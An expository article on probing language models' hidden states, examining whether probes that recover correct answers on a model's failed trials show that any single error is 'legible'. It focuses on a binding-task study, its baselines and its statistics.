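# Probe accuracy on a model's failures, and whether any single error is legible

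## Model errors, probes and accuracy on failed trials

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds while it runs. A researcher gives a language model a prompt, records the numbers the model computes before it answers, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as the grammatical role of a word or the correct answer to the question in the prompt. Since 2023, several groups have found that a probe can predict the correct answer to questions the model gets wrong. They report this as an average over many wrong answers. It is much less clear what can be concluded from that average about a single wrong answer, and this depends on how the researchers trained the probe, selected the errors and counted the probe's correct predictions.

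### Missing information and unused information

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) opens with a model that names the wrong band when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model's weights may not store the answer, Oasis, or they may store it but the question as worded fails to bring it out. Both count as the same error in an accuracy score, but they have different remedies. A missing fact calls for a bigger model or more training data, while a stored but inaccessible one calls for better post-training or more computation when the model answers.

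Their measurements suggest that the second kind of error is common. On 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98%, yet without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Part of that gap arises because the test for knowing a fact is much stricter than the test for storing it. A fact counts as stored if the model reproduces it in either of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia context, but as known only if the model can answer all four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse.

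Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a smaller nudge, supplying only the first token of the right answer (a token is a word or part of one) and letting them continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Because the cue carries some information about the answer, they call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable" and test separately whether the model already had the fact.

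Both studies change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. With a probe, the researcher instead takes the numbers the model computed internally during the failed run, just before it gave the wrong answer, and checks whether the right answer can be read from them.

### Hidden states, layers and linear probes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how a transformer, the standard design for large language models, predicts the next token. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers of the same length throughout the model (512 in the original transformer, 12,288 in GPT-3). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms each vector on its own. Each step adds its result to the vector instead of replacing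 it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A hidden state is this vector at one token position after one layer.

After the last layer, a linear map converts the hidden state at the last token into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit. The last position of the prompt is therefore the natural place to look for an answer the model is about to give or miss. A model with 24 layers has 24 hidden states at that position.

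A linear probe is about the simplest reader one could apply to such a vector. For each possible answer $c$ it holds a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and given a hidden state $h$ it names the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat{c}(h) = \arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

A researcher fits a linear probe's weights on examples with known answers, without changing the language model. The model's own output step is also a linear map, applied to the last hidden state. So when the probe is right and the model is wrong, a different linear map, often applied to an earlier layer, has produced the correct answer.

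A simple probe is preferable because a powerful classifier might work out the answer itself or memorise its training examples, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a test in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise, and compared the result with performance on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. Belinkov also stresses that researchers train even a linear probe after the fact and apart from the model, so its success shows that the hidden state correlates with the answer, but not that the model uses that information to produce its output.

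### Training, validation and test folds

When a hidden state has more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on the training examples is therefore almost meaningless. Researchers divide their data into folds, then fit the probe on a training fold and score it on a separate test fold.

Choosing which layer to probe requires a separate fold of data. Suppose a model has 32 layers, a probe at each layer has a true accuracy of 0.50, and the researcher measures them all on the same 200 trials. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.035. If the errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be near 0.57 by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. The usual fix is to pick the layer on a validation fold and report accuracy on the test fold.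 *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, chooses the layer on a development set and reports scores from a separate test set.

A held-out fold also has to be independent of the training data. Hidden states from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so training a probe on some of them inflates its accuracy on the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore splits the data by question, so that no probe is tested on a state from a chain it was trained on.

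### The binding experiment

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, a preprint of September 2026 still under review, applied these methods to binding, the task of linking an attribute to the right entity when there are several of each. The information the model needs is certainly available, because it is in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, found vectors at the entity and attribute positions that mark which attribute belongs to which entity. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2026), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, report that models retrieve a bound item partly by its position in the list, and that this mechanism becomes noisy for items in the middle as the list grows. A long enough list therefore produces errors to study.

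In each trial in *Legible Failures*, a program draws eight entities from a pool of 47 nouns and eight "obligations" from a pool of 25 action words, pairs them at random and writes out the pairs. (For each model, it first drops any word that the model does not treat as a single token.) A distractor block of 64 random tokens follows. The prompt ends with a query for one of the eight entities, and the model should produce the obligation paired with it. The trial counts as correct if the right obligation has the highest logit of all the obligations in the pool.

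The program draws new pairs for every trial, so neither the entity's name nor anything the model learned in training can reveal the entity's obligation. This removes an ambiguity in probes on factual questions, which might be detecting general familiarity with a topic.

Each run generated 600 trials, shuffled them and split them into three folds of 200. It fitted a probe at every layer on the first fold, chose the layer with the best accuracy on the second, and refitted the probe at that layer on both folds together. All reported numbers come from the third fold. The chosen layers were between about halfway and nine-tenths of the way through the network. For 10 of the 16 models, the chosen layer changed between repetitions, mostly by a layer or two. For Pythia-410M, the weakest model on the task, it varied between layers 14, 19 and 21 of 24, about what one would expect if none of its layers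 stands out.

The central quantity is failure-conditioned accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{failures on which the probe names the correct obligation}}{\text{all failures in the test fold}}$$

The model's own accuracy on these trials is zero because they are the trials it got wrong. A probe that guessed uniformly from the whole pool would score about 1/25, or 0.04. The paper compares the probe with a stricter baseline of 1/8, or 0.125, which is the score of a guesser who knows which eight obligations the prompt contains but not which entity has which.

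Probe accuracy on failed trials is hard to estimate for a model that rarely fails, so the experiment's design set a minimum of 30 expected failures per test fold before any runs. With 30 failures and a true accuracy of one half, the standard error is already $\sqrt{0.25/30} \approx 0.091$. The paper reports no figure when the expected number of failures is below 30. The experiment covered 16 openly available models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, OPT, OLMo, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder series, with three random seeds each.

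### Probe accuracy on the failures

Two models had fewer failures than the floor. Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of trials correctly, which leaves about 4 failures in a test fold of 200, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct answered 94.3% correctly, which leaves about 11. Ravulapalli and colleagues give these values for the other fourteen models; the number of failures follows from the task accuracy.

| Model | Task accuracy | Failures per test fold | Failure-conditioned accuracy | Range over three seeds |
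|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.535 | 93 | 0.653 | 0.574–0.733 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.259 | 148 | 0.639 | 0.571–0.673 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.374 | 125 | 0.529 | 0.508–0.542 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.687 | 63 | 0.519 | 0.484–0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.447 | 111 | 0.339 | 0.277–0.419 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.230 | 154 | 0.337 | 0.299–0.382 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.204 | 159 | 0.295 | 0.287–0.307 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 86 | 0.276 | 0.236–0.345 |
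| Pythia-1B | 0.226 | 155 | 0.235 | 0.191–0.273 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.356 | 129 | 0.218 | 0.200–0.232 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.229 | 154 | 0.150 | 0.138–0.171 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.273 | 145 | 0.138 | 0.115–0.158 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.173 | 165 | 0.086 | 0.067–0.101 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.109 | 178 | 0.077 | 0.056–0.097 |

The probe's mean accuracy on failed trials is 0.321, which is 0.196 above the baseline (the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.101 to 0.296). The median is 0.29, so on a typical model in this set the probe identifies the right obligation in somewhat under a third of failures.

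Probe accuracy is above the baseline for twelve of the fourteen models, but for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and OLMoE-1B-7B it exceeds the baseline by only 0.013 and 0.025, which is within sampling error even with the three seeds combined. For the other two models, accuracy is below the baseline, between 0.04 and 0.125. This can happen because the probe has to choose among the whole pool of words, while the baseline guesser chooses among eight.

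Across models, failure-conditioned accuracy tends to rise with task accuracy (Spearman's rank correlation +0.63, p = 0.017). We would expect the opposite if weaker models' failures were more readable because they included more easy trials, where the binding might survive in the hidden state. The relation is loose, and models with similar task accuracy can differ widely. Pythia-1.4B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B answer 0.259 and 0.273 of trials correctly, but the probe recovers 0.639 of the failures on the first and 0.138 on the second.

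The authors also report a second implementation, with separate code and hardware, on an easier version of the task with four pairs and no distractor block. For all eight models tested, the probe's accuracy on failed trials was above the baseline of 1/4, ranging from 0.474 to 0.799. But it fell to near the baseline in variants where a later instruction overwrites a pair, or where a pair holds only within a marked region of the prompt.

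A separate control that changes only the queried entity indicates that the probe tracks the query, not just the words present. The paper also presents an error detector based on disagreement between probe and output, and a way to steer models toward the answer the probe decodes. Both depend on the probe readings described here.

### The sampling error for one model

It helps to work through a single row. OLMo-2-7B answers 68.7% of trials correctly, so a test fold of 200 holds about 63 failures. Its failure-conditioned accuracy of 0.519 means that the probe names the right obligation on about 33 of them. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent trials is

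$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.519 \times 0.481}{63}} \approx 0.063$$

and a rough 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.40 to 0.64. Pooling the three seeds as separate draws gives about 188 failures and narrows the interval to 0.45–0.59.

That range is wide, but it lies well above the baseline. Guessing at 1/8 would get about 8 of the 63 right, with a standard error of 2.6, and 33 is more than nine standard errors above that. Accuracy across the three seeds ranged from 0.484 to 0.550, a spread no larger than chance would produce with 63 failures each. For this model, the probe almost certainly beats the baseline on average, but a single test fold can't establish whether it recovers four-tenths of the failures or six-tenths.

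### Resampling models instead of trials

Ravulapalli and colleagues calculated the interval around the overall margin, +0.101 to +0.296, differently. They used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They first averaged each model's margin over its three seeds. Then they drew fourteen models at random from the fourteen, with replacement, so that some could appear more than once and others not at all, and averaged the margins of that draw. They repeated this 20,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

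They could have resampled trials instead. A simple binomial calculation from the table puts the resulting interval at about ±0.012 around the mean, some eight times narrower. But that interval would only reflect how much the average margin might change if someone ran more trials on these same fourteen models. All trials from one model pass through the same weights, so a thousand more trials on Pythia-1.4B would make the estimate for that model more precise but provide no information about OPT-1.3B. The authors want to draw conclusions about language models beyond the ones they tested, and for that purpose they have fourteen observations rather than several thousand.

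So the interval is for the average margin in a population of models, with these fourteen treated as a sample. It is unclear what that population is, because the fourteen were not chosen at random. They are open models of modest size, and nine of them come from two series, Pythia and Qwen2.5, whose members have a lot in common. Treating them as fourteen independent draws therefore probably makes the interval somewhat too narrow. The failure floor also removes the two models that do best on the task. As the authors point out, those two would have the most readable failures of all if the correlation with task accuracy continued upward, but they have only 4 and 11 failures per fold, which is too few to check.

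Nine of the fourteen models have margins outside the interval, ranging from −0.048 for Pythia-410M to +0.528 for OPT-1.3B. The interval is for the mean margin, and it can be narrow even when individual margins vary widely. Each model's figure is itself a mean over failures, so a narrow interval around that figure could likewise hide wide variation among individual failures.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, February 2026) examines what it calls procedural hallucinations, in which a model misreports a value stated in its own context. In one task, the prompt assigns a value to one key and a competing value to a second key, with filler text between them that repeats the competitor, then asks for the first value. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B was right on only 20% of 800 trials. The researchers trained a linear probe on half the trials and tested it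 on the other half, looking at errors where the model had named a wrong candidate. The probe found the correct value on 0.739 of these errors at the final layer, against 0.083 at a middle layer. This was the best of four conditions; the others, with longer filler or a different task, gave 0.390, 0.354 and 0.124. The paper gives chance as 2%, based on about 50 candidate words. The stricter kind of baseline used in *Legible Failures* would count only the values that the prompt assigns. With two keys and two values, that baseline is one half, which 0.739 exceeds and 0.390 (the same task with 512 filler tokens) does not. The other task gives a single key three values in turn and asks for the first, so its baseline is one third; 0.354 is barely above that and 0.124 is well below. The confidence intervals for the paper's headline accuracies cover variation between prompts from the same generator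 but, as the paper states, not a change of model. The result therefore applies to one model on many prompts, whereas the +0.196 applies to many models.

Ravulapalli and colleagues note that their measurement is an average over a model's failures and "identifies no individual trial as legible". The probe was right on about 33 of OLMo-2-7B's failures, but a probe sometimes names the right word by luck, and one fitted to a different 400 trials might have been right on a different 33. It therefore remains open whether any single failure is reliably readable, how many are, and which ones.

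## What an above-chance average establishes

Researchers usually conclude from such figures that some of a model's failures carry readable information about the correct answer. The argument has four premises:

1. On the failures, the probe names the correct answer more often than the baseline.
2. A strategy with no information about which answer is correct could not beat that baseline on the same trials.
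3. The probe's advantage comes from the hidden state, and not from something the probe memorised or worked out for itself.
4. What the probe picks up in the hidden state concerns the question asked, and not merely which words the prompt contained.

The first premise could be wrong only because of sampling error, and ten of the fourteen models in the binding experiment exceed the baseline by more than that error. Three others are harder to check.

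### Chance on a set of failures

Keeping only the trials a model got wrong changes the odds of guessing right. In the binding task the prompt lists eight obligations, one of which is correct. A probe that perfectly reproduced the model's output would score zero on the failures, however good the model was overall. Picking at random among the eight listed obligations scores 1/8. But on a failure the model's own answer is wrong by definition, so picking among the other seven scores 1/7. (This assumes that the wrong answer was one of the eight. If the model named some other word from the pool of 25, ruling it out gains nothing.)

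| Strategy | Score on failures, 8 listed answers | 4 listed answers | 2 listed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the model's output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick among the listed answers | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pick among the listed answers other than the output | 0.143 | 0.333 | 1 |

On a yes/no question, detecting the model's error also identifies the correct answer. A probe that picked up only the model's output and some sign of an impending mistake, such as an unfamiliar topic, would therefore give the correct answer on every failure it detected. With eight possible answers, the same information rules out only one of them, which raises the score from 0.125 to 0.143.

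The binding result still holds under the stricter baseline. The mean margin falls from 0.196 to 0.178, and eleven models score above the baseline instead of twelve, because DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scores only 0.138. In the easier four-pair version, the lowest score was 0.474, above the stricter baseline of 1/3.

The probe is also unlikely to learn to avoid the model's answer, because Ravulapalli and colleagues fitted it on successes and failures together. If the model's accuracy is $a$, copying its answer is right on a share $a$ of trials, and picking among the other seven is right on at most $(1-a)/7$. Avoiding the model's answer is more accurate only when $a$ is below 1/8, which is true of only Pythia-410M among the fourteen models. For the others, training pulls the probe toward the model's answer, which lowers the probe's accuracy on the failures.

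That pull disappears when a model always fails. In the experiment by Karim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B got every trial wrong with 512 filler tokens, so the probe was trained only on failures. Wherever the model named the competing value, ruling out that value left only the correct one. The probe scored 0.390, which is low compared with what this elimination could achieve.

The same paper shows how much the choice of baseline matters when it converts accuracy into information. Fano's inequality gives the least information a reader needs to reach a given accuracy. For the probe's 0.739 in the 256-token condition, with about 50 equally likely candidates, that minimum is 2.32 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Karim and colleagues call this a proxy, because selecting errors may change how likely the candidates are. A larger problem is that merely knowing which two of the fifty candidates the prompt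 assigned provides $\ln 25 \approx 3.22$ nats, more than the probe's accuracy requires.

Selection can also make the listed answers unequally likely. Models retrieve items from the middle of a long list less reliably, so failures may cluster there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly answers 90% of queries about four of the positions and 10% of queries about the other four. It is right half the time overall, and 90% of its failures concern the four bad positions. Always guessing the same one of those four would be right on 0.9/4 = 0.225 of the failures, slightly above the probe's accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B's failures.

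The model's errors may follow a pattern too. If it tends to answer with a neighbour of the right item in the list, guessing one of the two neighbours of its wrong answer would succeed about half the time. Karim and colleagues include a separate term for this in their algebra, which is zero only if all wrong answers are equally likely. Breaking down the binding failures by list position and by the wrong answer given would show how much each effect matters.

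### What the probe memorises

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a random-label test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags.

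A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. We can therefore learn very little about ELMo from the network's extra tenth of a point on the real task.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) encountered the same problem in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, where they ranked neurons by how informative each was about a word's grammar. In some settings, a probe based on Gaussian distributions that was given neurons in random or even worst-first order beat a linear probe given them best-first. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, and they attribute much of its success to memorising words.

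The random tags have their own weakness because they ignore context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single fixed tag in the control. The best possible model for the control memorises each word's tag, so the subtraction compares two rather different tasks.

Recent studies tend to shuffle the real labels instead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled them across sequences. On a task of tracking whether a running count is odd or even, its control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. The shuffle can also control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning recovers the answer. States from early in a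 chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. Shuffling labels only among states at the same position lets the control probes use that shortcut too, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis still beat their controls.

The binding task gives the probe little to memorise, because the program redraws the pairs on every trial. The probe might still do the lookup itself if the final hidden state contained all eight pairs and the queried entity as separate pieces of information. But a linear probe is badly suited to this, because it adds up evidence from each entry of the vector, while a lookup has to use the query to select among the pairs.

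### What the probe computes

Arithmetic is a harder case because the prompt contains everything needed to work out the answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B IT, a small open model from Google, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They trained several kinds of probe on the hidden state at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the true sum. The model made only 3,329 errors on 319,972 problems, all but one in the first digit, so they built a set of 800 problems balanced between correct and incorrect answers and held out 30% of it for testing.

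Three of the probes (a logistic regression, a small neural network, and one that reads the digit as an angle on a circle) exceeded 90% accuracy in the deepest layers. A probe that fitted the digit as a point on a straight line failed throughout.

The 90% covers successes and failures together, but it puts a floor under the accuracy on failures. Let $A$ be the overall accuracy, $\varphi$ the share of failures in the set, and $f$ and $s$ the accuracies on failures and successes. Then

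$$A = \varphi f + (1-\varphi)s \quad\text{and}\quad s \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{\varphi}$$

With $A = 0.90$ and $\varphi = 0.5$, the accuracy on failures is at least 0.80. If failures made up only 40% of the test fold, the minimum would be 0.75. No simple guessing strategy comes close to either figure. The paper's one printed example of an error comes from a related task with word problems, where the model answers 2745 instead of 2645. Even if all the model's errors were off by one in the critical digit, guessing a neighbour of the model's digit would succeed only about half the time.

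Sun and colleagues then considered whether the probe itself was doing the addition. They trained neural-network probes at layer 5 of 26 to read the digits of the two numbers being added, and these were 88% to 100% accurate depending on the digit. The hundreds and tens digits of both numbers are nearly enough to determine the first digit of the sum, and if the reading errors were independent, the probes would get all four right about 82% of the time. A probe that could add should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available, but probes for the sum only became accurate much deeper in the network.

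This is decent but not conclusive evidence, because a later layer might store the two numbers in a form that a probe can add more easily. In that case, the probe's failure at layer 5 would not rule out that it does the addition itself at layer 25. Sun and colleagues reject the stronger reading, that the probe recovers a clean copy of the correct answer. They suggest that it refines "partial, noisy information about the result" already present in the hidden state, which may be the best short description of what a probe finds when the model fails.

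### Changing only the queried entity

Even a probe that does read information from the hidden state might detect only which obligations the prompt listed, or which came last, and not which one belongs to the queried entity. To test this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list of pairs fixed and queried all eight entities in turn. A probe that ignores the query gives the same answer all eight times and is right once, so it scores exactly 1/8. The probes scored between 0.11 and 0.98 depending on the model, averaging 0.371 above 1/8 (95% interval 0.243 to 0.503).

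The paper uses this control to support its claim about failures, but the figures seem to cover all trials. The two highest scores, 0.978 and 0.935, belong to Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had too few failures for the paper to report their accuracy on failures. The +0.371 average covers all sixteen models and would be +0.305 without these two. For each of the other fourteen models, the swap score is higher than the accuracy on failures, as expected if the figures include successes. The independent reimplementation also swapped queries, on four models. Its probes predicted the new entity's obligation 73% to 87% of the time and the old entity's about 10% to 13%, but the paper does not restrict these figures to failures either.

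The guarantee of 1/8 also breaks down once someone keeps only the failures. A probe that ignores the query is right on one query in eight for each list, and those hits might all happen to fall on trials the model got wrong. That worst case gives a ceiling, however. If hits make up at most 1/8 of all trials and failures make up $1-a$ of them, then a probe that ignores the query can be right on at most

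$$\frac{1/8}{1-a}$$

of the failures. This holds even if failures cluster at certain positions in the list. For Pythia-1.4B the ceiling is 0.169, and the probe scored 0.639. For OLMo-2-7B it is 0.40, against 0.519. Nine of the fourteen models exceed their ceilings, Qwen2.5-3B only just (0.218 against 0.194). For these nine, the probe must be using something that depends on the query. For the other five the data can't exclude a probe that ignores the query, though the ceiling assumes very bad luck.

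The experiment by Karim and colleagues lacks this safeguard. In its two-key task, the template always queries the first key, so the correct value always comes first. A probe that read only the order of the values could score as well as one that read the binding between keys and values.

### Two noisy readers

Even if the probe reads query-specific information from the hidden state on failures, an above-chance average does not establish that there is a distinct class of trials on which the model had the answer and did not give it. Ravulapalli and colleagues come close to suggesting that there is when they write that accuracy above the baseline measures "bindings the model held but did not use".

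But a much duller picture fits the same number. Every hidden state might contain a blurred trace of the correct answer. The output layer reads the trace one way, the probe reads it another way, and each makes mistakes. If the probe is right on 60% of trials and its mistakes are independent of the model's, then it's right on 60% of the model's failures, simply because it is right on 60% of everything. No trial need differ in kind from any other. (Neither reader is random, since each always gives the same answer to the same vector. The noise is in how the vectors vary from trial to trial.)

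If a probe and a model's output are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the output is right on 60% of the probe's failures. That would not show that the probe had the right answer and failed to output it. We can calculate the same figure for the binding experiment if the swap scores are a fair estimate of each probe's accuracy over all trials. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe is right on 28% of the model's failures, and the model is right on about 36% of the probe's. On OLMo-2-7B, the figures are 52% and about 41%. On Pythia-1.4B, where the probe is more accurate than the model, they are 64% and about 6%.

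The same estimates show that the probe's errors and the model's are not fully independent. On OLMo-2-7B, the probe is right on roughly 85% of the model's successes but only 52% of its failures. Some trials are hard for both, perhaps because the trace is fainter. This complicates the objection but doesn't remove it, because trials can vary smoothly in difficulty without including a separate class of answers that are "known but unsaid".

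In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied where probes and outputs disagree in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-choice questions. They sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", each does better on a different subset of questions. They reserve "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They take that label from earlier work without endorsing its implications.

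Only the third kind resembles a model knowing an answer but not giving it, and it was rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other two datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

A weighted average of the probe and the model's output beat the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, the output scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. If the probe had already captured everything the output did, averaging in the output would not have helped. The probe also learned from labelled examples, while the model answered without them. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three datasets. These models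 are small by current standards and the study used one prompt format per experiment, so the proportions may not carry over. The classification still applies, and probe accuracy averaged over a model's failures combines all its categories.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), two of the binding study's authors, narrow the interpretation further in a later paper, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They construct a model that chooses between two answers. The first answer always scores 0 and the second scores −2 or −1, depending on which answer is correct, so the model always picks the first. A probe on the hidden state is right on every failure, but so would be anyone who looked at the second score. A probe can therefore be right on every failure even when the output scores still show which answer is correct.

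They tested this on Pythia-1.4B with lists of six pairs. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the model's scores for the candidate words. On 193 failures of the fully trained model, the hidden-state decoder was right on 14.0% and the score decoder on 18.1%, with no detectable difference in log loss, a measure of how well their probabilities fit. Both figures are close to the 16.7% expected from picking at random among the six listed obligations, so this comparison is too weak to show much either way. The correct answer was the model's second choice on 43 of these failures, or 22%, which is about what picking at random among the five listed obligations the model did not choose would give (20%).

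Another set of trials, with probes at a selected layer, shows the mixture more clearly. The same model failed on 272 of 400 trials, and the probe was right on 225 of those failures. In 78 of the 225, about a third, the model gave the correct obligation a probability of at least 1/6, which is an even share. In the other 147, it gave less.

### The claim about the set

Even granting the two-readers objection, if a probe reliably beats the baseline strategy on the failures, the hidden states must carry information about the correct answer beyond what the baseline uses. Without that information, no probe could beat the baseline except by luck, however it was trained. Noise in the reading can lower a probe's accuracy but can't supply the missing information.

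Let $r_i$ be the probability that the probe would name the correct answer on failure $i$ if the measurement were repeated, and let $b$ be a baseline that accounts for how the failures were selected. If every $r_i$ were at or below $b$, their average would be too, so an average above $b$ means that at least one failure has $r_i > b$. For each of the nine models that exceed the ceiling on query-blind probes, there is at least one failure on which a linear map of the hidden state picks out the queried entity's obligation more often than a probe that ignored the query could.

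The claim could be true even if the output scores contain the same information, or if the model's errors themselves contain information about the answer. It also isn't about any particular trial. The probe is either right or wrong on a single trial, and one result doesn't give a rate, so $r_i$ is undefined until someone specifies what it means to repeat the measurement on that failure.

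## What it means for one error to be legible

For any one of OLMo-2-7B's failures in the binding experiment, the prompt, the model's weights and the trained probe are all fixed, so applying the probe to the hidden state repeatedly always gives the same word. To get a rate for a single failure, something has to vary between repetitions, such as the probe's training data, the distractor text or the wording of the prompt. Each choice can give a different rate for the same failure.

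Ravulapalli and colleagues call a failure legible if the correct pairing "remains linearly recoverable" from the hidden state although the model gives the wrong word. That is clear enough for an average over many failures. For a single hidden state, it could mean at least five things:

| Criterion | What varies |
|---|---|
| The probe was right once | Nothing |
| Some linear probe is right | The probe, without restriction |
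| Retrained probes are usually right | The probe's training data |
| The probe stays right on redrawn prompts | The distractor or wording, and so the hidden state |
| The probe gives the correct answer a high probability | Nothing |

### One correct prediction

If one correct prediction is enough to make an error legible, about 33 of OLMo-2-7B's 63 failures are legible. But guessing would get about 8 of the 63 right, so a single correct prediction could be either a reading or a lucky guess.

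Asking whether any linear probe could read the correct answer avoids depending on which probe the researchers trained, but every failure meets this criterion. If the correct answer is $c$, a probe with all its weights set to zero and $b_c$ as its largest constant predicts $c$ for every hidden state, even one that is pure noise.

Requiring one probe to fit all 63 failures hardly helps, because a linear probe can generally fit any labels on so few examples. The criterion is meaningful only if the probe was trained on other trials.

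### Equally accurate probes that disagree

Which failures look readable can depend on the choice of probe, even among probes that do well on other trials. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study predictive multiplicity, in which almost equally accurate classifiers give conflicting predictions for the same cases. Their simplest example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. Two diagonally opposite corners are positive and the other two are negative. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier can get at most three corners right. There are four ways to do this, each with its error at a different corner. All four classifiers score 75%, any two of them disagree on 50 points, and there is no point that all four get right.

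The same thing happens with real data. For 5,380 people in a dataset on rearrest, the most accurate linear classifier had an error rate of 32.7%. Marx and colleagues searched all linear classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. One of these changed the prediction for 17% of the people, and 44% of the people got a different prediction from at least one of them.

Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If the better one has error rate $R$ and the other at most $R + \varepsilon$, they disagree on at most $2R + \varepsilon$ of the cases. This limit is useful when errors are rare, but probes are wrong on many of the failures. Two probes could each be right on 33 of OLMo-2-7B's 63 failures and have only 3 of those in common. For ten of the fourteen models, failure-conditioned accuracy is below one half, so two equally accurate probes could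 succeed on entirely different failures. Probes trained on the same task probably overlap much more than that, but average accuracy doesn't show how much more.

### Retraining the probe

A better test is to save the hidden states from one failed run, train many probes, each on fresh trials, and count how many predict the correct answer. The failure is legible if most of them do. This is easy in the binding task because the program can generate as many training trials as needed. With a fixed set of questions, researchers would have to resample the same examples, and the probes would be more alike than probes trained on fresh data. Fully repeating the procedure also means choosing the layer again for each probe, since that choice can change with the training data.

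Retraining removes most lucky guesses. If the hidden state contains no trace of the answer, retrained probes will tend to predict different words, and few of them will be right. Retraining also gives a sensible result when equally accurate probes disagree. In the square example, a classifier picked at random from the four has a three in four chance of being right at any given corner.

Retrained probes can agree even when other good probes would not. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the rearrest data, varying only the penalties on the weights. These models' predictions conflicted for 10% of the people, compared with 44% in the exhaustive search. The researchers warn that such a sample can reveal conflicts but can't rule them out. This seems tolerable for legibility, since we want to know what ordinary training finds, and it wouldn't typically find a classifier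 built to contradict the others on one trial.

Shared bias is a more serious problem. Suppose every retrained probe predicts the obligation listed last, whatever the query. On a failure where the queried entity is last, all the probes are right every time, even if the hidden state contains nothing about which obligation belongs to which entity.

The query swap from the binding experiment can reveal this on a single trial. If the probes still output the same word when the query is switched to the other seven entities, their success on the original query is no evidence about the binding.

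### Redrawing the prompt

The researcher could instead keep the probe and change the prompt, for example by using the same pairs and query with 64 new distractor tokens. If the probe stays right, it can still read the right answer despite different kinds of interference. That is arguably closer to what people mean when they say a model "held" the right answer.

But each new prompt produces a new hidden state, and the model may now answer correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher redraws the distractor 100 times. The model fails on 30 of these prompts, and the probe is right on 15 of those failures and on 63 of the 70 successes. The probe's accuracy is 0.78 over all the redraws but 0.50 over the failures, because most of its correct predictions are on successes.

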